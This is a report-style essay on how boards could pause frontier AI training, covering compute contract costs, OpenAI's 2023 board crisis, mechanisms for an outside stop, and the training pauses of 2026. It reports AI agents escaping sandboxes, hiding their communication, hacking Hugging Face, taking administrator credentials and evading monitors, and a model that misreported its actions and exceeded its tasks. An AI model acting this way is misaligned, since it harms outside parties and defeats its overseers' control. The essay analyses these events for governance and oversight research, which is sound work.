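Anthropic can leave some of the largest contracts more easily than others. The exit terms below come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

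| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased chips) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
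| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach and does not correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | After a serious, uncorrected breach, or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The SpaceX contract is the flexible one, but that is of little use in a short pause. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, so if it cancelled, it would owe roughly $9.3 billion during the notice period and then lose the machines. SpaceX can give notice too. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* reports that Musk described an earlier version as "a 180-day lease" that either side could cancel afterwards.

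About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as securing finance or permits, or on usable termination rights. But only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Almost all of the first year's bill is therefore fairly firm, so a board that ordered a pause that year could not reduce it much.

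### The cost of a two-week pause

Suppose the board stops work for two weeks. If Anthropic's payments for the year were spread evenly, the capacity would cost:

$70.7 billion ÷ 365 × 14 = $2.71 billion.

The earlier figure of $69.8 billion gives $2.68 billion, so the answer is about $2.7 billion either way. This is an upper bound for an average fortnight, because it assumes that every chip is idle, including those serving customers. The bound would be higher late in the year if more capacity had arrived by then.

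A pause in training affects only part of this capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or about 66%, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic could also move some of the idle chips to paying customers. The last line of the table assumes, for illustration, that it could move half.

| What stands idle for two weeks | Calculation | Cost of the idle capacity |
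|---|---|---|
| Everything | $70.7 billion ÷ 365 × 14 | $2.7 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | $2.71 billion × 66% | $1.8 billion |
| The same, with half the chips moved to customers | $1.79 billion × 50% | $0.9 billion |

Pausing one run would cost even less, since other research could continue. Anthropic's actual spending leads to a similar estimate. Its computing bill for the third quarter was $9.86 billion, or about $1.5 billion for two weeks of all its computing. The forecast is higher because the company is adding capacity quickly.

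Moving training chips to customer work is realistic at the moment. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its supply, and that it manages computing as one resource shared by all its work. Rollout workers would probably be the easiest to move, because answering customers is similar work. In the third quarter, the company bought $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, or about $760 million every two weeks, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. Idle training chips could replace some of that capacity if they were suitable and Anthropic had not already signed for it.

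Spare Google TPUs would be harder to rent to another company than spare Nvidia processors. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said that TPUs carry a higher re-leasing risk because fewer customers can use them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*.

A manager who tells the board that a pause will "cost $2.7 billion" omits that Anthropic owes nearly all of that money whether it trains or not. The pause wastes capacity the company has already agreed to buy, but it adds little to the bill. Under a pay-as-you-go contract, stopping the run would save money. Take-or-pay terms remove that saving, which makes a pause less attractive but still affordable. The $2.7 billion is less than 2% of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

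Delaying the next model could cost more than leaving the chips idle. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers would keep paying for existing models during a pause, so Anthropic would not lose all of this revenue. But if a competitor released a better model in those two weeks, some customers might leave and not return. No one can calculate that loss in advance, and managers who oppose a pause have a reason to overestimate it.

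### When a long pause brings in the suppliers

A two-week pause seems unlikely to cause a contract problem with Anthropic's largest partners, though *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that a pause could. Under take-or-pay terms, the developer bears nearly all of the cost. Google and Amazon receive their minimum payments even if the chips sit idle, so they have little reason to object.

The argument is stronger for a pause of many months. Half a year of idle capacity would cost up to $35 billion at the current rate, or about a quarter of Anthropic's cash and credit. Falling revenue could also trigger a financial penalty. Under a deal from March 2026, Anthropic can pay some of Broadcom's lease charges with up to $42 billion in convertible notes, a form of debt that the holder can exchange for shares. The notes normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate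 rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the extra interest would be:

$42 billion × 4% = $1.68 billion a year.

This arrangement does not forbid a pause, but a board considering a long one would hear from its finance staff about a penalty that grows with the damage to sales.

A long pause might also help a competitor. If Anthropic gave up its SpaceX capacity to save money, Musk's company could use the same chips to train Grok. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, although he expected the opposite. Directors who feared a less careful competitor might therefore prefer to keep paying for idle machines.

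### Does ownership make a pause easier?

A company that owns its computers needs fewer people to carry out a pause. Google's engineers can stop a run, lock the checkpoint and search every company cluster for copies without sharing sensitive details with a supplier. Google also doesn't risk losing a rental contract while the machines are idle. It can give idle TPUs to its other products or its cloud customers, and it has no revenue target to meet for a supplier like Broadcom. SpaceX, which already rents machines to others, could do something similar with idle capacity at Colossus.

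If Google's managers told Alphabet's board that they had stopped a run, the directors would have to rely on their word, because the same managers control the scheduling software, the power records and the staff who could check both. An outside record would be even more valuable at SpaceX, where the founder, Elon Musk, controls the company, but he has the least need of anyone to provide one.

A renter's suppliers at least keep their own records. If Anthropic stopped a large run at the Texas site, Hut 8 should see electricity use fall, and Lambda might see less traffic between its chips. A board could compare their records with what managers had told it. The suppliers would only have to report what their machines were doing, not judge whether the model was dangerous.

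The evidence becomes much weaker if Anthropic uses the idle chips to serve paying customers. Power use would stay high, and a supplier might not be able to tell customer work from reinforcement learning, which also mostly involves running a model. Reassigning the chips is therefore the cheapest way to pause, but also the hardest to confirm from outside. A board that expected a dispute might reasonably leave some chips idle for the first few days while an outside specialist checked the run, then release them for customer work.

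When a company rents its computers, the supplier might be able to confirm to an independent board that a training run has paused, but it does not yet enforce the board's orders. Owning the computers is better when managers accept an order to pause and want to carry it out quickly. Renting could be better when they resist, but only if the board has arranged in advance for suppliers to share their records or act on its instructions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have such an arrangement.

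### Proposals for an outside stop

Three kinds of proposal would give outsiders a larger role in pausing a training run. All of them build on existing technology, but most of the rules needed to pause training with it do not exist.

| Mechanism | What exists | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting by cloud providers | Records of power use, chip use and bills | A duty to tell an outsider that a run is continuing during a pause |
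| Shared authorisation | Software that requires two people to approve an action | A board committee or outside body as one of the two |
| Hardware-based verification | Chips that can prove which software they have loaded | Chips that record training or stop without a renewed permit |

Reporting by cloud providers would be the easiest measure to introduce. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous uses. It would not have covered American customers such as Anthropic. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, went further. It would have required companies that operate computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' resources promptly.

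A developer could arrange something similar without a new law. Its contract with Amazon might require Amazon to send weekly usage records to the board's safety committee as well as to management. During a pause, the committee could ask for them daily. But each supplier sees only its own machines. Anthropic has at least eight large suppliers, so the committee would have to combine their reports to find a run that had moved between suppliers. Google would also be reporting on itself whenever it trained Gemini.

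Shared authorisation would let the outsider veto a run rather than report on it. Suppose the software needs a digital permit to start or continue a large run, and the permit expires every three days unless both the chief scientist and the safety committee approve its renewal. If the committee withholds its approval, the run stops when the permit expires. As with a required safety case, those who want to continue would have to justify it.

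The developer could protect the checkpoints in the same way. It would encrypt them and split the key into three parts, held by management, the committee and an outside evaluator. Any two parts would unlock a checkpoint, so the committee and the evaluator could restart a run that managers had stopped without reason, but managers could not restart one alone. Large runs break down often, and the software would have to open a checkpoint again for each recovery, which would help to enforce the rule.

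This arrangement works only if nobody can bypass it. Engineers who maintain the permit software could disable the check, and a running model's weights sit unencrypted in the chips' memory unless the hardware protects them. The committee would also need someone available at night and at weekends, because a member's absence could stop a harmless run. Letting a deputy approve short extensions would reduce that risk.

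A supplier could hold one of the approvals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft control many of Anthropic's machines, and because they also own shares in the company, Delaware's section 122(18) would cover a contract with them. For example, Anthropic could promise Amazon not to continue a run on Amazon's machines after its safety committee had ordered a pause, and authorise Amazon to suspend the job if the committee asked. Amazon would only have to confirm that the request came from the committee, without deciding whether the model was dangerous. This would do more to prevent a supplier from acting on its own interests than a general right to suspend unsafe runs would.

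Hardware-based verification is meant to let outsiders check that a pause is being followed even when the developer owns all the computers. Some current chips can produce a signed statement of the software they have loaded, a process called attestation. Cloud customers use it to check that a provider hasn't tampered with their work. During a pause, an outside inspector could use it to check that the developer's chips were running an approved program to serve customers and not a training job. More ambitious designs would have each chip record a fingerprint of the model's weights at intervals, or stop working on large jobs unless a regulator renewed the chip's permit.

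These designs face several practical problems. Anthropic uses four families of chip, and an inspector would need reliable evidence from all of them. Google helps design the TPUs that would provide evidence about its training runs. An owner with physical access to a chip has years to look for a way to feed it false information. The millions of chips already in use may lack the necessary features. A permit system that could switch off a data centre would also be an attractive target for hackers or a hostile government, and a fault in it could stop hospital and banking services as well as a dangerous run.

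A board that wants to overrule its managers could get most of the benefit of such hardware from supplier records, a second approval and an evaluator with access to the cluster, so it does not need to wait. Special hardware would be more useful for a pause across several companies. Anthropic objected to stopping alone because competitors might continue. Google and Anthropic cannot inspect each other's software to see whether the other has stopped. If both could check a signed record from the other's chips, each would have less reason to restart out of fear that the other already had.

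## November 2023: OpenAI's board removes its chief executive

If managers refuse an order to pause a training run, a board's last resort is to dismiss them. Four of OpenAI's directors used that power on 17 November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four then left the board. This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer's board making a legally valid decision and failing to uphold it, although the dispute did not concern a training run.

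### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and had no duty to increase its profits. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that.

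Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI at first and more than $13 billion by 2024 without receiving a board seat, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. It did receive access to OpenAI's technology. Some of Dario Amodei's team, then at OpenAI, thought this access went further than Altman had told them, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article on Karen Hao's book about the company.

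In 2019, five of the eight directors came from outside the company. By November 2023, the board had three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) and three insiders (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever). If all six voted, the outsiders needed a fourth vote from an insider to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever provided it.

### A safety board that Microsoft did not wait for

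In 2022, a different safety body failed to stop a test of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release, but Microsoft tested the unreleased model on users of its Bing search engine in India without that board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays a New Yorker investigation.

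In a letter to Altman, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), wrote that Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists asked questions. Warren and Trahan call the body "OpenAI's safety board", while The New Yorker's reporters describe it as a joint one, which would mean that Microsoft ignored a body it had helped to create.

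The board's members never had the chance to refuse. The rules required their approval, but nothing in the software enforced this. Microsoft could run the model, so it could give users access to it without that approval. A committee that orders a pause in training has the same problem if a partner holds a copy of the checkpoint.

The complaints against Altman also involved the same safety board. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

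### How the directors built their case

Sutskever told the court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). At the outside directors' request, he compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in an email designed to disappear. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

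According to PYMNTS, Toner said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed his role in OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She told a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

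Sutskever thought it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported her removal. If Altman had removed her, the majority against him would have shrunk to three votes to two, and replacing her with an ally would have produced a tie. This may explain part of the directors' hurry, though Sutskever blamed it on their inexperience.

### The five days

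On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was fired. In a statement published by OpenAI (2023), the board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid" with the directors but gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as their chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

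Executives soon told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that letting this happen would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner answered, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these qualified.

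The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the other directors supported the idea more than he did. Toner denied this and said she had not arranged the call, according to Marketing AI Institute. The proposal had some basis in OpenAI's policy, as the company had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors received nothing.

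By Sunday, Murati was trying to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Gioino reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees made the threat. A less reliable summary of the later testimony, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, gives a count of more than 750 signatures, or about 97% of the staff. Murati signed first, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever, who had told Altman he was dismissed, also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

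The board agreed on Tuesday 21 November to rehire Altman. According to Mint's *Why was Sam Altman fired by OpenAI in 2023?*, he wanted the directors who had dismissed him to leave, and the departing directors demanded an independent inquiry into his conduct. The inquiry went ahead, and all of those directors except D'Angelo left. Bret Taylor, as chair, and Larry Summers joined D'Angelo on the new board, and OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Altman regained his board seat when the inquiry ended in March 2024.

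### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers oversaw the inquiry and hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In the summary OpenAI published, they concluded that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

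The lawyers also criticised the directors for removing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or letting him respond. The directors had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The witnesses mostly agree with WilmerHale about the loss of trust. Toner said that all four directors had concluded they could not believe what Altman told them. Murati testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, gave colleagues a more personal explanation, writing in a 19 November email that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is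 at stake*).

The accounts differ more on safety. Toner complained of false information about safety processes, among other things, and in one section of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the Deployment Safety Board. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help the creation of safe AI. Warren and Trahan cite a November 2023 news report that the directors were partly worried about selling new technology before they understood its consequences.

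These accounts are consistent with the review if the directors had not judged any particular model to be dangerous. They had concluded that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, including about safety reviews. A board in that position has a safety problem even if every model is harmless, because it has no good way of knowing when one is dangerous. The published summary separates trust from safety more sharply than the directors' own reasons did.

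Outsiders cannot check the lawyers' reasoning. OpenAI released only a summary, and Mint, citing The New Yorker, reports that the lawyers gave their findings in oral briefings. The two directors who supervised the review had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so a finding against him would have cast doubt on that agreement. The trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business added sworn testimony but did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

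### How staff, Microsoft and investors won

The directors rehired Altman because they would otherwise have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees. Nobody outside the board had the power to reverse its decision to remove him. Investors could not vote the directors out, and no court ordered them to take him back.

Many of those employees owned equity, and OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion. If the company collapsed, they would lose the sale and most of the value of their shares. They had all signed agreements putting the mission ahead of their financial stake, but those agreements did not bar them from resigning.

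Apart from money, even an employee who shared the directors' concerns had a good reason to oppose them once most of the staff looked likely to leave. According to Sarkari Forms, Campbell, a former employee who had worked on long-term safety, testified that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

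Microsoft made the threat to leave believable. Hundreds of researchers who resign from an AI company normally need new funding and chips to continue their work. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had access to its technology, so it could offer the staff both without cutting off OpenAI's supply. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's return and said he had been trying to stabilise OpenAI, but he acknowledged preparing to hire the staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. That preparation helped Altman more than a demand would have, whatever Nadella intended.

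TIME reported that venture capital firms also put pressure on the board. They had no votes, but they had leverage because OpenAI needed more money to train its next models. A year later, investors used that leverage more openly when they put $6.6 billion into the company on the condition that the money would convert to debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business.

The directors weakened their position by not explaining their decision. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose, and he called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Publishing examples might have exposed Murati as the source of the screenshots, just after the directors had put her in charge. But without examples, employees had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to examine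 the accusation against him. The directors then lost Murati's support as well.

### Would a pause have met the same resistance?

The board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, and the dismissal was legally effective. The directors did not ask anyone to stop a training run or hold back a model, so the crisis did not test a board's power to pause training, and no engineer had to choose between the directors' order and a manager's.

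Employees would have much less to lose from a short pause than they did from Altman's dismissal. They would keep their jobs, their leader and probably most of the value of their shares. The directors could also show them the evidence. If a board halted a run for two weeks because the model had disabled part of its monitoring software, engineers could examine the logs themselves, and some of them may have reported the problem. In 2023, the evidence consisted of private conversations and screenshots that hardly anyone had seen.

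On the other hand, a pause leaves the chief executive in place. He can tell employees that the board is panicking and that a competitor will overtake them, and he decides which employees see the logs. If he refuses to stop the run, the directors are back to considering whether to dismiss him. The events of November 2023 are most relevant at that point, because he would know that OpenAI's chief executive was reinstated.

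### Too weak, or badly prepared?

Toner and McCauley concluded that the arrangement itself was the problem. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes them as writing that "even with every advantage", self-governance of OpenAI's kind "will not suffice". They wanted governments to take an active role, because a company's own rules become unenforceable when breaking them is profitable enough. Jesse Fried sees the episode as a case of mission guardians harming their own cause. He pointed out to Gioino that Altman is still in charge while the safety-minded directors have gone. Sutskever and Murati have each since founded an AI company, and neither gave it guardians who could override investors.

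The rival explanation is that this board prepared badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters". He had passed on, without checking it, a claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. He also did not ask the lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misrepresented, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the Deployment Safety Board. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

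Each explanation suits the people who offer it. Toner and McCauley look better if no board could have won, and Microsoft, which Nadella runs, gained from the board's defeat. OpenAI's lawyers drew out much of Sutskever's testimony about the process, and he owns a stake in the company worth about $7 billion. Still, his admissions carry weight because he was describing flaws in his own work, and WilmerHale found similar flaws.

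Better preparation would have removed some of the opposition. The directors could have checked the screenshots, found an interim chief executive who was committed to staying, briefed Nadella shortly before the announcement, and given employees several documented examples that evening. Someone like Campbell might then not have signed the letter. But the share sale would still have been at risk, and Microsoft would still have had chips and jobs to offer. A well-prepared board could probably have held out longer and negotiated better terms. It is much less certain that it could have kept Altman out, and a single case is not enough to tell.

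### Later changes and the failures they address

OpenAI and Anthropic have since fixed several of the weaknesses that the crisis exposed, though OpenAI's changes do more to help a board decide well than to help it withstand a revolt.

| Failure in 2023 | Later change | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The directors' main weapon was dismissal | OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without removing anyone | Its power over training is uncertain |
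| The evidence came mainly from two executives | OpenAI opened an anonymous hotline for staff in March 2024 | Someone still has to report the problem and pass it to the directors |
| The directors lacked experience of boards | OpenAI recruited directors who had led large organisations | Business experience does not help them interpret training logs |
| Microsoft had no warning | OpenAI gave it a non-voting observer | Microsoft gave up the seat in 2024 |
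| Investors could press for a reversal | OpenAI made commitments to two attorneys general; Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote | OpenAI still needs investors' money; Anthropic's founders may oppose a pause themselves |
| Almost all the staff could leave together | No direct remedy at either company | Employees own more valuable shares, and competitors want to hire them |

The hotline is useful only if its reports reach the board. In August 2024, Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the hotline had received and how many had gone to the directors. A hotline could have given the outside directors in 2023 more than one source of information and a reason to investigate before they acted.

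Anthropic's trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, so OpenAI's crisis could not repeat exactly at Anthropic. But if the trustees got the board to stop a training run, Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

Neither company could forbid its staff to resign, but a board could make a walkout less likely. It could agree with employees in advance on what evidence would justify a pause, and promise to show that evidence to a group of engineers within a day. It could also postpone any planned share sale instead of cancelling it, so that employees could still sell their shares after a two-week pause.

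## The training pauses of 2026 and who ordered them

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its most advanced models twice in 2026, and Anthropic paused some of its training as well. Both companies presented these decisions as their own. The US government imposed the only stop that a developer openly opposed, and it applied to two finished models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The table lists the main pauses, some of which overlapped.

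| When it began | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's training and its other models | 18 days until the government lifted its order |
| July or earlier | Staff use of a long-running OpenAI model | Use of other models | Unclear; OpenAI later restored limited access |
| After 19 July | RL on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment | Some research, under tighter controls | Two weeks |
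| After 19 July | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| 23 July | Outside cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's models | Unclear | Unclear |
| Summer | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Training in other environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September | RL and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days |
| 28 September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work inside OpenAI, once the September pause ended | OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November |
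| November | Release of Anthropic's next model | Work inside Anthropic | At least six weeks |

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, but the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in training by May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company started reinforcement learning (RL) runs in May and June for several research models it did not plan to release. One of them, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, later led the attack. Many copies of the model, known as agents, ran at the same time during training. Most were supposed to work alone, and many without internet access, but they could install software through a service called Artifactory.

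On 12 May, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking others for a missing file, and agents began to use the service as a message board. By 26 May, one had found a way to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for it, and agents later shared such methods with one another. Training seems to have made the problem worse. During one run, agents probed the systems around them more and more often, and the rewards reinforced the habit.

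A release veto could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the model. A right to pause training might have helped if its holder had known what was happening. A team inside OpenAI noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the first security incident in July did not understand how serious either was, so they might have reassured an independent director who asked about the run.

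That first incident gave OpenAI a chance to stop. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory. Staff removed exposed passwords, closed one of the routes the agents had used and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then resumed cybersecurity tests too soon, without correcting the behaviour that had damaged the service. By 8 July, the agents had regained access to the internet and built a new message board.

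The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Stuck agents looked for answers elsewhere. On 10 July, one found working Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. Over the following days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

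OpenAI also withdrew the long-running model from its own staff because of the model's persistence. In July, OpenAI said that earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but this one often looked for a way out.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they connected the tests to the attack, and on 21 July they disclosed OpenAI's involvement. They also quarantined the model's weights. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had also hacked four other services.

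With administrator access, the agents might have been able to restart a job or copy a checkpoint elsewhere, which could have made a pause difficult to carry out. OpenAI's account describes no attempt by the agents to resist the shutdown, but engineers could not have counted on that beforehand. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI tested the monitor on an attack it already understood, so the estimate may overstate how early the monitor would detect a new one.

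### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, which stopped the rollout workers in those runs. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then decided, one workload at a time, what could resume.

The company also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It did not say that it had paused pretraining. During the pause, staff strengthened the barriers around the research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended monitoring to more of the work.

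On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which gave the company a separate reason for caution. OpenAI says Astra did not take part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model from the same family used signing-key material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator credentials. OpenAI placed all work with Astra and other cyber models under its strictest security rules. Many of these workloads had still not moved to the new systems when the company announced the pause on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended.

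OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. This was sensible because a pause can delay research on controlling a model as well as work that makes it more capable. A board that orders a pause would need to decide which safety experiments can continue, and these might use the same model and tools as the dangerous run.

### The largest run, held until 28 August

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer. It used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards before committing more computing power. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

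It is unclear whether the largest run had started before the attack. In August, OpenAI called it "planned", which suggests it had not, but in September the company said it had "restarted" the run. If the run had not started, OpenAI delayed a launch, which is easier than interrupting a run after weeks of work. Still, the two-week pause did interrupt RL on other advanced models, and OpenAI was able to resume it.

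OpenAI's main accounts of the pause did not include the cost of the new security measures. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and still launched Astra by early September despite the delay. By 11 September, Astra was using so much computing capacity that OpenAI had stopped new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company this short of capacity could use chips left idle by a training pause to serve customers, if the chips were suitable. OpenAI's willingness to stop again later that month also suggests that managers considered the first pause bearable.

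### The September pause and how it ended

At a staff meeting before 11 September, Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with competing developers, though Siddiqui notes that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI then paused frontier model training on its own, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September.

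The September pause was broader than the summer one, covering internal use of OpenAI's frontier models as well as RL. There must have been some exceptions, because before the restart OpenAI used its strongest models to run teams of AI agents that tried to break out of its research systems. An independent body that pauses internal use would probably be asked to allow the same exception.

The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They also discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Engineers repaired the faults, tightened network restrictions and improved monitoring and shutdown systems before training resumed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

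The Tribune reported that, according to OpenAI, the tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from the company's monitoring. That statement doesn't exclude a route that takes considerable skill to find, or one that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used it. Managers may reasonably accept that risk, since no test can rule out every escape. But a safety committee might have set a stricter standard, such as a fixed number of days without a successful escape.

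OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they found in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this, according to The Straits Times. The review was separate from the tests before the restart. Outsiders had no chance to challenge the restart before it happened, unless OpenAI consulted them privately.

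### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while its training was still paused, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

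Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas. She said that safety decisions involve a trade-off and that the company set a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. Shelving the release did not in itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model or training it further. The September pause restricted both, but only until 1 October.

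Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, called OpenAI's caution a good decision in an interview broadcast the next day, WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*. She said there was no settled science of how to develop AI safely, and that each company had to weigh reassuring evidence against worrying evidence and did so a little differently. Her point also applies to boards, since two careful directors could read the same results for GPT-6.1 Astra and disagree about whether to release the model.

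### Anthropic's summer halts

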